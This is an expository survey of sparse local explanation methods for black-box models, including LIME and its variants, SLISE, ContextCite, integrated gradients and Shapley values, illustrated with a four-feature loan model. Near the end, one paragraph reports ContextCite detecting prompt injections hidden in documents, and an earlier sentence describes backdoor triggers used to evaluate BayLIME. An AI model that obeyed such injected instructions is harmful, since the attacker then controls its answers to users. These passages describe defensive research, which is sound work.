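# Sparse local explanations of black-box models and their fidelity to the model

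## Explaining one prediction with a few features

A sparse local explanation is a short list of input features that accounts for one output of a predictive model. For example, the explanation for a loan rejected by a bank's model might be the applicant's missing credit history, and the explanation for a message marked as spam might be two of its words. Researchers in explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that studies such explanations, build them mostly for black-box models, whose workings nobody can read directly.

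*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons for calling a model a black box: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as most deep neural networks are, or it may be proprietary, like COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Either way, one can still query the model by submitting an input, recording the output, then altering the input and submitting it again. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls a method model-agnostic if it needs only such queries. The paper's own method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs near the one being explained.

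A local explanation concerns one output for one input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset. The two can differ because a feature that matters greatly across the population may have no effect on the prediction for a particular applicant, and the reverse also happens.

### A loan model with four features

Take a lender whose model reads four yes/no features of an applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: a (has a job), b (has a credit history), c (owns a home) and d (has savings). The model computes

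score = 4ab + 2c + 0.5d

and approves the loan if the score is at least 3. An applicant with all four features scores 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 and gets the loan. An explanation method would not see the formula, only the applicant going in and the score or decision coming out. With the formula to hand, a reader can check what the method reports.

The term 4ab adds 4 points when the applicant has both a job and a credit history, and nothing otherwise. Those 4 points are enough to reach the threshold, but the 2.5 points from a home and savings together are not. Approval therefore depends only on whether the applicant has both a job and a credit history. This is an interaction, which means the combined effect of several features is not the sum of their separate effects.

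The model's score depends on all four features, but its decision depends on only two. Whether home ownership "matters" to the model can therefore have a different answer for the score than for the decision.

### Short explanations and sparse models

The usual argument for short explanations is that people can take in only so much. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Molnar's textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends giving one to three reasons. People also shorten the explanations they give each other, and according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science findings, they rarely if ever expect the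 complete cause of an event.

US credit regulation also favors short explanations. Lenders who refuse an application must give the principal reasons. The official interpretation of this rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, so reasons that are merely plausible are not enough.

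Experiments with human readers show that short explanations save time, but they do not show that people misunderstand longer ones. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations slowed participants down and satisfied them less, but had little effect on whether they answered correctly. In six later experiments, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), extra length added around 10 seconds to response time and new concepts added around 20. The number of lines had a statistically significant effect on response time in only one of the two domains tested.

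There is also an argument for including more features. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares explanations of a loan refusal that name a few key features with others that include all relevant factors. It hypothesizes that people value a selective explanation according to how well the chosen features fit their existing beliefs, and that fuller explanations tend to reduce bias. Molnar's chapter on *LIME* describes the number of features as a compromise the user has to set, because fewer features make the small model easier to read but more may let it follow the black box more closely.

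A few features can explain a single prediction even when the black-box model is large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, distinguish global sparsity, such as the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model, from decision sparsity, the number of features needed to explain one decision. For example, a lender's model may contain dozens of features, but an applicant may be refused because a missing credit history outweighs everything in their favour.

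Using German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, researchers counted how many of a person's features they had to reset to typical values before the prediction flipped. Three of their models used up to all 20 features, but the average count ranged from 1.58 to 1.74. The average was about four on a dataset of home-equity credit lines, so the count varies with the data.

A second result shows the difference between the two kinds of sparsity more clearly. On census income data, Sun and colleagues started from a typical person and counted how many of a real person's feature values they had to copy in to get the model's prediction for that person. The average was 1.95 for a linear model with 88% of its coefficients at zero, and exactly 1 for a linear model with no zero coefficients that they had trained specifically to allow short explanations.

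### Scores or a set

Explanations of single predictions come in two main forms. An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output and in which direction. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts flu, in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. An attribution is sparse if all but a few of its numbers are zero. A selected set, or rationale, is a small group of features with no numbers attached. For the loan applicant, it might be "job and credit history".

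A set of features does not rank its members or show whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. An attribution must assign separate numbers to the job and the credit history, although the loan model contains only a joint contribution of 4 points. The model's formula does not determine how to split those points between the two features, so a method that divides them needs its own rule.

Most methods that query the model share a procedure. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analysed 26 of them and found that each removes groups of features and observes the effect on the model. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they observe, and how they summarise the observations as scores or a set of features.

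### Masks and the value function

A mask is a pattern of ones and zeros, one digit per feature, in which 1 keeps the feature's value and 0 removes it. For the loan applicant, 1010 keeps the job and the home and removes the credit history and the savings. If S is the set of kept features, the value function v(S) is the model's output with only those features in place. Where each removed feature takes a fixed replacement value r, the definition is

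v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

with f the model, x_S the kept values and r_rest the replacements for the others. In the loan model every removed feature becomes 0, so v({a, c}) = 4·1·0 + 2·1 + 0.5·0 = 2.

Covert and colleagues place two conditions on such a function. It must return the model's ordinary output when no features are removed, and it must not depend on the values of any features that are removed. Blurring part of an image, a common technique, breaks the second condition because large shapes such as mountains stay visible.

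Four features allow 2⁴ = 16 masks, few enough to list in full for the applicant who scores 6.5:

| Home (c) and savings (d) | Score with a and b both kept | Score with a, b or both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Only home kept | 6 | 2 |
| Only savings kept | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Both removed | 4 | 0 |

The four masks that keep both a and b lead to approval, and the other twelve lead to refusal. Twenty features give 1,048,576 masks, and a text of 100 words gives more than 10³⁰. Outside toy cases, a method cannot query the model on every mask, so it has to sample or search.

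### Ways of removing a feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so one cannot leave a field blank. Covert and colleagues list fourteen ways around this. The simplest is to insert zero. Similar methods insert another fixed default, such as the column's mean, a grey patch in an image, or a placeholder word in text. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) used the string UNKWORDS for text, black patches for medical images, and column means for tables.

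A fixed value used to replace a removed feature has its own meaning. In the loan model, 0 means "no", so removing b shows how the model would treat the same person without a credit history. In an income column, 0 would mean that the person has no income, not that their income is unknown.

The method can replace the removed features with values drawn from other records, which avoids having to choose a single replacement value. It queries the model on each version and averages the outputs. Drawing from all records gives the marginal value E[f(x_S, X_rest)], while drawing only from records that share the kept values gives the conditional value E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Here f is the model, x_S is the set of kept values, X is a random record and E is an average.

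Suppose 80% of all applicants have a credit history, but 95% of those with a job, a home and savings do. For the applicant who scores 6.5, removing b lowers the score to 2.5 if b is set to 0, to 4 × 0.8 + 2.5 = 5.7 under the marginal rule, and to 4 × 0.95 + 2.5 = 6.3 under the conditional rule. The credit history therefore looks decisive under the first rule and almost irrelevant under the last, although the model and the applicant are the same.

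Covert and colleagues favour the conditional rule as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but concede that it is hard to compute. Lenders face a similar choice. The CFPB accepts reasons found by comparing each of the applicant's factors with the average for either those who only just passed or all applicants, and these two comparisons can identify different factors.

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Sridhar and colleagues show an image model that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the brain as healthy after they black out irrelevant patches, even though the tumour is still visible. They call this missingness bias. Random draws cause a similar problem in tabular data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to census records and found that about 73%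 of the resulting records were physically impossible, with values such as a negative capital gain. Using noise that preserved the correlations between columns did not reduce that share.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the removal rule with the scores. This seems like a minimum requirement, given how much the loan applicant's scores change with the removal rule.

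### Three questions about fidelity and accuracy

People who ask whether an explanation is "accurate" may be asking any of three questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box. Its local fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's on inputs near the one being explained, whether or not those outputs match the true outcomes. The result depends heavily on which inputs count as near. Burger fitted surrogates around 50 inputs on the decision boundary of a synthetic classifier. The average squared gap between surrogate and classifier was 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but 0.109 in the zone closest to the input, which is the part the explanation is supposed to describe.

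A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs and still rely on different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model well with a rule based on race, which the model does not use. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) likewise reports that when an open language model stands in for a closed one, agreement between their predictions does not imply agreement between their attributions.

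One can test whether the selected features alone preserve the prediction by removing all the others and querying the black box again. This test, known as sufficiency, needs no surrogate. For the loan applicant, keeping only a and b lowers the score from 6.5 to 4, which is still enough for approval. The set therefore passes the test as an explanation of the decision, but not of the score. Any flaw in the removal rule also affects the result.

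Comparing the accuracy of the black box with that of an interpretable model built from the explanation requires the true labels, which in the lender's case are records of who repaid. The rule "approve if the applicant has a job and a credit history" matches the loan model's decision on all 16 possible applicants, so it approves the same bad borrowers and has the same accuracy. An interpretable model that matches the black box imperfectly can be more or less accurate than the black box.

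A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs and still predict the actual outcomes less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured this gap using R², the share of variation that a model reproduces. A linear surrogate for a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network. An ordinary linear regression trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, so it would be a better choice than the surrogate for anyone who wanted a readable model for predicting costs.

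Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using homes in the middle range of incomes. Within that range, the network's surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network did. Among homes in the highest-income tenth, which the training data left out, the surrogate predicted more accurately than the network, although its fidelity to the network was nearly the same in both groups.

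## Fitting a sparse linear model around one input

A weighted sum of a few features is about the simplest readable approximation of a black-box model. No weighted sum can approximate a complicated model everywhere, but one may come close for inputs similar to the one being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea, and many later methods keep its outline and change one or two steps.

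### LIME step by step

LIME first rewrites the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. The parts are words for a text and super-pixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike, for an image. The black box may work on something different, such as word embeddings, which encode each word as a list of numbers. The interpretable representation records only whether each part is present, so the original input becomes a row of ones.

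LIME then draws masks at random. For each mask, it picks how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which parts. It turns the mask back into a full input by deleting the dropped words or greying out the dropped super-pixels, and runs the black box on the result.

Masks that leave the input mostly intact count for more in the fit. LIME gives each altered input z the weight

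π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input and D is a distance (cosine distance for text, straight-line distance for images). The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

The surrogate g is a linear function of the mask, and LIME looks for the one that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z′ is the mask behind z, and the sum runs over all samples. The first part is the weighted squared gap between surrogate and black box. The second part, Ω, is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, which makes K a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

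Checking every group of K features would take too long. A text of 100 words has about 1.2 billion groups of six. LIME therefore picks the features with Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty lets features in one after another, until K have entered. The penalty also shrinks the weights that survive, so LIME then drops it and refits those K features by ordinary least squares. The whole algorithm is short:

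1. Draw a mask, build the matching input, query the black box, and store the mask, the output and the kernel weight. Repeat N times.
2. Select K features from the stored samples with Lasso.
3. Refit the weights of those K features by weighted least squares and report them.

Querying the model takes nearly all the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network, took around ten minutes.

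"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two limits of the method. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" can't be explained by which patches are present, because the tone is in all of them. And if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user.

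### The loan applicant's surrogate

The loan model has only 16 masks, so one can fit the surrogate to all of them without sampling. With equal weights and no limit on the number of features, least squares gives

score ≈ 2a + 2b + 2c + 0.5d − 1

The weights for the home (c) and the savings (d) match the model's formula exactly. The linear fit replaces the formula's 4ab term with 2a + 2b − 1. A job adds 4 points in the half of the masks that keep the credit history and nothing in the other half, so its average effect is 2. The credit history also has an average effect of 2, for the same reason.

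This surrogate is off by 1 point on every mask. It is too low when the applicant has both a job and a credit history, or neither, and too high when the applicant has only one of them. For example, it gives the applicant with all four features a score of 5.5 instead of 6.5. The scores have a variance of 4.0625 across the masks and the mean squared error is 1, so R² is 1 − 1/4.0625, or about 0.75.

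With K = 2, the job, the credit history and the home are tied, because each has a weight of 2 and accounts for the same share of the variation. Any two of them give an R² of about 0.49, so the fit doesn't favor the pair that decides the loan. If the method reports the job and the home, its surrogate, 2a + 2c + 0.25, predicts a score of 4.25 for someone with only those two features, which is above the threshold of 3. The actual model scores that person 2 and declines the loan.

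Using the proximity kernel breaks the tie. With straight-line distance, D² is the number of removed features, so each removal multiplies a mask's weight by e^(−1/σ²). Masks without the credit history then get less weight, and the average effect of the job moves from 2 towards 4. Fitting the surrogate to the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score also breaks the tie.

| What the surrogate imitates | a | b | c | d | Intercept | R² |
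|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all masks equal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Score, kernel with σ = 1 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2 | 0.5 | −2.14 | 0.87 |
| Decision, all masks equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.67 |

In the last two rows, K = 2 selects the job and the credit history. In the second row, those two features have a combined weight of 5.84, although together they add only 4 points to the score. A LIME weight estimates the effect of removing one feature from inputs near the one being explained, not that feature's share of the total. Shapley values do add up to the output being explained.

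### LIME's original tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, and limited both so that no prediction depended on more than 10 words. LIME then selected 10 words per review. On average it recovered over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model on both datasets. A greedy method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change the prediction.

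The limit of 10 words guaranteed that a short, correct explanation existed, so the test shows that LIME can find one when it exists. It did not cover networks whose output depends a little on thousands of features, where there is no known correct explanation to compare with LIME's.

Other experiments tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanations listed words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on newly collected web pages. A version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0% on those pages, although it had scored lower on the original test data. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers could mostly pick the one that generalised better.

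In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether the students trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then showed the students the same predictions with LIME's explanations and asked again.

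| Students (of 27) who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow as a feature it might use | 12 | 25 |

The experiment was small and had no comparison group that saw a different kind of explanation or just looked at the pictures a second time. The planted flaw also suited LIME, because snow occupies its own patches of the image, unlike a sepia tone. The result shows that LIME can help people notice a flaw that its explanations can express. Measuring how often it misses a flaw, or suggests one that does not exist, requires tests on many models.

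### Kernel width

Users of LIME must choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used three values of σ to explain one prediction of a random forest on a wine dataset. Raising σ from the default of 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. Lowering it to 0.1 made every weight zero, so the explanation was empty.

The empty result is surprising because the model should be easier to imitate in a smaller neighbourhood. It occurs because LIME draws its samples first and weights them afterwards. In the loan example with σ = 0.1, removing a single feature multiplies a mask's weight by e^(−100), so the applicant's unaltered record is practically the only sample that affects the fit. A constant fits one point as well as any other surrogate, so any penalty on the surrogate's coefficients pushes them all to zero.

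s-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues' fix for LIME, can remove features partially. For instance, it can fade an image patch by 5%, where LIME would grey it out completely. It draws samples at distances of order σ from the input and weights them equally. As σ shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the black box's gradient at the input, the rate at which its output changes with each feature.

With the best width for each method, s-LIME reached an R² of 0.73 and LIME 0.10 for a deep network on engine-noise recordings. For a small neural network on the COMPAS reoffending data, the figures were 0.79 and 0.31. But s-LIME brought little or no improvement on models built from decision trees. Their output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation is empty again. The method also doesn't work for text, because a word cannot be partly absent.

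In the same experiments, LIME recovered only 52% of the features used by a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, while s-LIME recovered all of them. As in LIME's original test on product reviews, the model was simple enough that the features it used were known. LIME's recall of above 90% in that test therefore does not carry over to every sparse model.

No single width suits every input. For three inputs to the same deep network, the best widths (σ) were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Gaudel and colleagues found that the width with the highest R² also tended to recover the relevant features best. Users can therefore choose a width by its R², which they can compute without knowing which features the model uses.

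### Samples that miss the decision boundary

Reducing the kernel width cannot help if few samples fall in the region that matters. For numerical tables, LIME's software draws artificial records that follow the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whichever record it is explaining, and relies on the kernel to make the result local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues tested this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018), using an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The classifier's boundary bends sharply, yet LIME produced lines of similar slope for three points far apart, because features that matter across the whole dataset obscured those that matter locally.

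An alternative, Local Surrogate (LS), first searches for the classifier's decision boundary. It draws points in a growing sphere around the input until the classifier assigns one to the other class. It then samples evenly around that point and fits the surrogate there, so both classes are likely to appear in the training samples.

To compare methods, Laugel and colleagues measured how well each surrogate reproduced the black box's classes within a small ball around the input. They used the AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 for guessing. The black box was always a random forest. "LIME-K" is LIME with a kernel width tuned for the dataset.

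| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel closed only a small part of the gap, so on these datasets where the samples were placed mattered more than how they were weighted. This is consistent with Burger's finding that a surrogate's error was largest in the zone closest to the input.

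Sampling at the boundary also changes what the explanation is about. LS describes which features separate approval from refusal at the nearest point where the decision changes. This is nearly the same as explaining why the model approved the loan when the applicant is just above the threshold. But if the applicant is far above it, the nearest boundary may lie among quite different applicants, and the features that matter there may not be the ones that made the score so high.

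### Variation between runs

LIME's samples are random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, show this with a photograph that an image network labels "Bernese mountain dog". On their hardware, LIME could process only about 100 samples in 20 seconds, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different patches. They also repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. Agreement was very low for small samples, particularly below about 200, and rose as the sample size grew.

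More queries are the obvious cure, but they cost time or money. BayLIME instead combines the new samples with a prior estimate of each feature's weight. In a simplified case with one feature, its answer is a weighted average:

weight = [λ / (λ + m)] · prior estimate + [m / (λ + m)] · estimate from the samples

Here λ is the number of samples the prior counts as, and m is the number of new samples after adjusting for their kernel weights and noise. If the prior counts as 50 samples and the new queries count as 100, the prior gets a third of the weight in the estimate. The prior's contribution is the same in every run and does not depend on the kernel width, so repeated explanations agree more and are less sensitive to that width.

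Zhao and colleagues took priors from LIME explanations of similar inputs, from a method that uses the network's gradients, and from a tool that detects backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into a model, such as a small sticker that makes it misclassify a traffic sign. The location of the trigger is known, so one can measure how much of it an explanation covers. The overlap rose slightly, from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one attack, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another.

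Agreement between runs is weak evidence of fidelity. A method that ignored the black box and always returned the prior would be perfectly consistent. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad". With no prior information, BayLIME was as inconsistent as LIME, so all of the added stability comes from the prior. The user therefore needs grounds for trusting that prior.

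### Curved boundaries

A linear surrogate cannot follow a curve, however well its samples are placed. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which replaces the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). A MARS model is a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to a knot t and rises linearly after it. With several hinges, the model could represent an effect of income on a loan score that is steep up to some level and flat beyond it. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from a ball around the input, a technique it takes from LEMON, an earlier method that keeps the linear surrogate.

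Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five tabular datasets, with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the black box's. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON changes only the sampling, so most of HF-LIME's improvement came from better samples and the rest from the hinges.

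Some of LIME's errors in these tests were very large. At its default width, on breast cancer data with a neural network as the black box, its RMSE was 0.985. Always predicting 0.5 would have been more accurate, since that can't miss a probability by more than 0.5. In the same setting, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. This was one of two results in which LEMON's linear surrogate beat HF-LIME's hinged one.

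The drawback is a less readable explanation. HF-LIME gives each feature one number by adding up the coefficients of all hinges that involve it, but a single number cannot describe an effect that rises and then falls. The experiments measured only how closely the outputs matched, not whether HF-LIME identifies the right features or whether people can use its explanations.

The loan surrogate lacks the product ab. Hinges in single features would not improve it, because each feature takes only the values 0 and 1, and a straight line already passes through any two points. MARS and other surrogates with interaction terms can include products, but the number of possible products grows quickly with the number of features.

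### Fitting to real records

The methods so far all query the black box on artificial inputs, many of which could not occur. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with SLISE, which fits a linear surrogate to existing records and the black box's outputs for them. The surrogate must pass exactly through the record being explained. Among all such surrogates, SLISE searches for one that stays within a chosen error tolerance ε for as many other records as possible, and it ignores the rest as outliers.

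In formal terms, let r be the gap between surrogate and black box for one record, and n the number of records. SLISE minimises

Σ (r²/n − ε²) over the records with r² ≤ ε², plus λ · (sum of absolute weights)

Every record within the tolerance lowers the total by almost ε², so including one more record lowers it more than fitting the others a little better. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which keeps the explanation sparse. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. SLISE starts with an easier, smoothed version of the problem and reduces the smoothing step by step.

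Björklund and colleagues' clearest example is a neural network that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from simulated proton collisions, by whether a quark or a gluon started them. Changing the measurements at random could produce jets that violate the conservation of energy, and the network was not trained on such jets. The network rated one jet 84% likely to come from a quark. SLISE attributed this rating to the jet's narrow shape and high momentum, which is consistent with the physical theory of quark jets.

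They compared SLISE with LIME and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on several measures. One was the error at the explained record, which is zero by design for SLISE and SHAP. LIME's error there was sometimes larger than that of a single linear model of the whole dataset. Another measure was coverage, the share of other records that the surrogate also predicts well. SLISE did best on coverage, as expected, since it optimises for almost the same thing.

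Real records also have a drawback, because their features tend to occur together and a surrogate cannot separate the effects of two features that rarely vary independently. If almost every applicant with a job, a home and savings also has a credit history, a surrogate that omits credit history will disagree with the model on few additional records, and the penalty on the weights may cause the fit to leave credit history out. Rudin's objection that a surrogate can match the outputs while relying on different features applies here too. Artificial inputs can vary these features independently, but they may describe cases that never occur. They may be the better choice for auditing how a lender's model treats unusual applicants.

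### Several good explanations for one input

A related method, *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022), fits a local linear model for every record at the same time and arranges the records on a two-dimensional map so that those with similar explanations lie close together. On a dataset of Boston house prices, its surrogates were practically exact at the explained records, with an average loss of 0.00, compared with 0.26 for LIME and 0.11 for a single linear model of all the data.

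The map also shows that some records have more than one good explanation. For a black box that returns the largest of three numbers, if the first number is the largest, the local explanation is that the output equals the first number. If the first and second are tied for largest, "equals the first" and "equals the second" fit equally well. SLISEMAP found this in the housing data, where some records fitted well into several parts of the map with clearly different local models.

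Most methods report only one explanation, so the user can't tell whether others fit equally well. Two runs of LIME may disagree because they used too few samples, in which case more queries will resolve the disagreement. They may also disagree because both explanations fit, as with the three tied pairs of loan features. In that case, a prior like BayLIME's would make the runs agree by hiding one of two valid explanations.

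### Sentences in a language model's context

The same sparse fit can show which parts of a document led a language model to write a particular sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues call this problem context attribution in *ContextCite* (2024). The context is the material given to the model along with a question, such as a set of news articles. The features are parts of the context, usually sentences, and are called sources. A source counts if it caused the statement, even if it doesn't support the statement, so a sentence that the model misread should get a high score.

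ContextCite samples masks over the sources, with every subset equally likely, and deletes the sources that each mask leaves out. It then computes the probability p that the model would write the same statement given the shortened context. The surrogate predicts log(p/(1 − p)) rather than p, because a linear function is unbounded and p must lie between 0 and 1. Lasso fits the surrogate, whose weights are the attribution scores. ContextCite uses no proximity kernel, so a typical sample lacks half of the context.

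Sparsity reduces the number of masks needed. In one example the context had 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 masks. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 equations, because infinitely many solutions fit perfectly. Lasso can still find a good one if most of the true weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by removing sentences one at a time, and found that only a small number changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more, even in long contexts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, and gives the same reason for needing fewer masks than sources.

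Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models on question answering and news summaries, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of sources. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients or sentence similarity. The attention-based scores came close for one model but did poorly for the other.

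ContextCite was also used to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's answer. It gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, in sets of only about 20 each. In one of the misses, the model had refused to summarise an article about a lake, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the injected text, so the test had probably counted a correct explanation as a miss.

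A linear surrogate suits this task when the effects of the sources add up, as those of the two main sentences did in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' worked example. When a question needs one fact from each of two documents, the sentences stating those facts may interact as the job and the credit history do in the loan model. The surrogate would then assign each sentence only part of their joint effect, because the other sentence is missing from half of the samples that contain it.

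Each mask requires a full pass through the language model, so attribution takes a lot of computation in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations in which an AI agent works on a task over many turns. Each attribution uses 64 passes over the conversation, compared with one for methods that read the model's attention. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are needed to approximate, with a guarantee, the effect of removing each source, assuming that the model's behaviour is stable.

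## Scoring every feature and keeping the highest

LIME limits the number of features before it fits their final weights. Many other methods score every feature, so the user must rank the scores and keep the top few to get a short explanation. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) divides these methods by the access to the model they need. White-box methods, such as integrated gradients, use the model's parameters and gradients, while black-box methods, such as Shapley values, use only its outputs.

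### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

s_i = ∂f/∂x_i

For an image, plotting the size of each pixel's gradient gives a saliency map. A single backward pass through a neural network computes every gradient at once, but it requires access to the network's internals. Someone who can only query the model can approximate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, which takes one extra query per feature.

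The loan model's features are yes/no, so taking a gradient means treating its formula, 4ab + 2c + 0.5d, as if it also accepted fractions. For the applicant with all four features, the gradients are 4 for the job, 4 for the credit history, 2 for the home and 0.5 for the savings. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Every value here is 1, so the scores stay the same and add up to 10.5, although the model's output for this applicant is only 6.5. The sum is 4 too high because the 4 points that require both the job and the credit history are counted once for each.

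Gradients can also miss features that matter, a problem called saturation. Suppose the lender instead gave 4 points to anyone with a job or a credit history, using the formula 4·min(1, a + b). For an applicant with both, slightly reducing either a or b leaves the score unchanged, so both gradients are zero.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

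IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The baseline represents an input without the features, such as a black image, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Like the plain gradient, IG needs access to the model's internals.

In the loan example with a baseline of all zeros, every feature equals α along the line. The job's gradient is therefore 4α, which averages 2, and the same holds for the credit history. The other two gradients are constant. The scores are 2, 2, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 6.5. In general, IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Under the either-or rule, the job and the credit history would also get 2 points each, because the gradient is 4 on the first half of the line and zero on the second.

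The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a person with a job and nothing else, the job gets 0 and the credit history gets all 4 points. The total is still 6.5 because this baseline person also scores zero. Sarpong and Commey use a similar product of two features to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong, since they compare the input with different baselines.

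### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them to a model, start with every feature removed and add the features back one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the value function v when that feature arrives:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

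The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and d is the number of features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. In the loan model, the job adds 4 points if the credit history comes before it, which happens in half of all orders, and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 2.

| Attribution for the loan applicant | Job | Credit history | Home | Savings | Sum |
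|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| IG, baseline with no features | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| IG, baseline with a job only | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Shapley values, removed features set to 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

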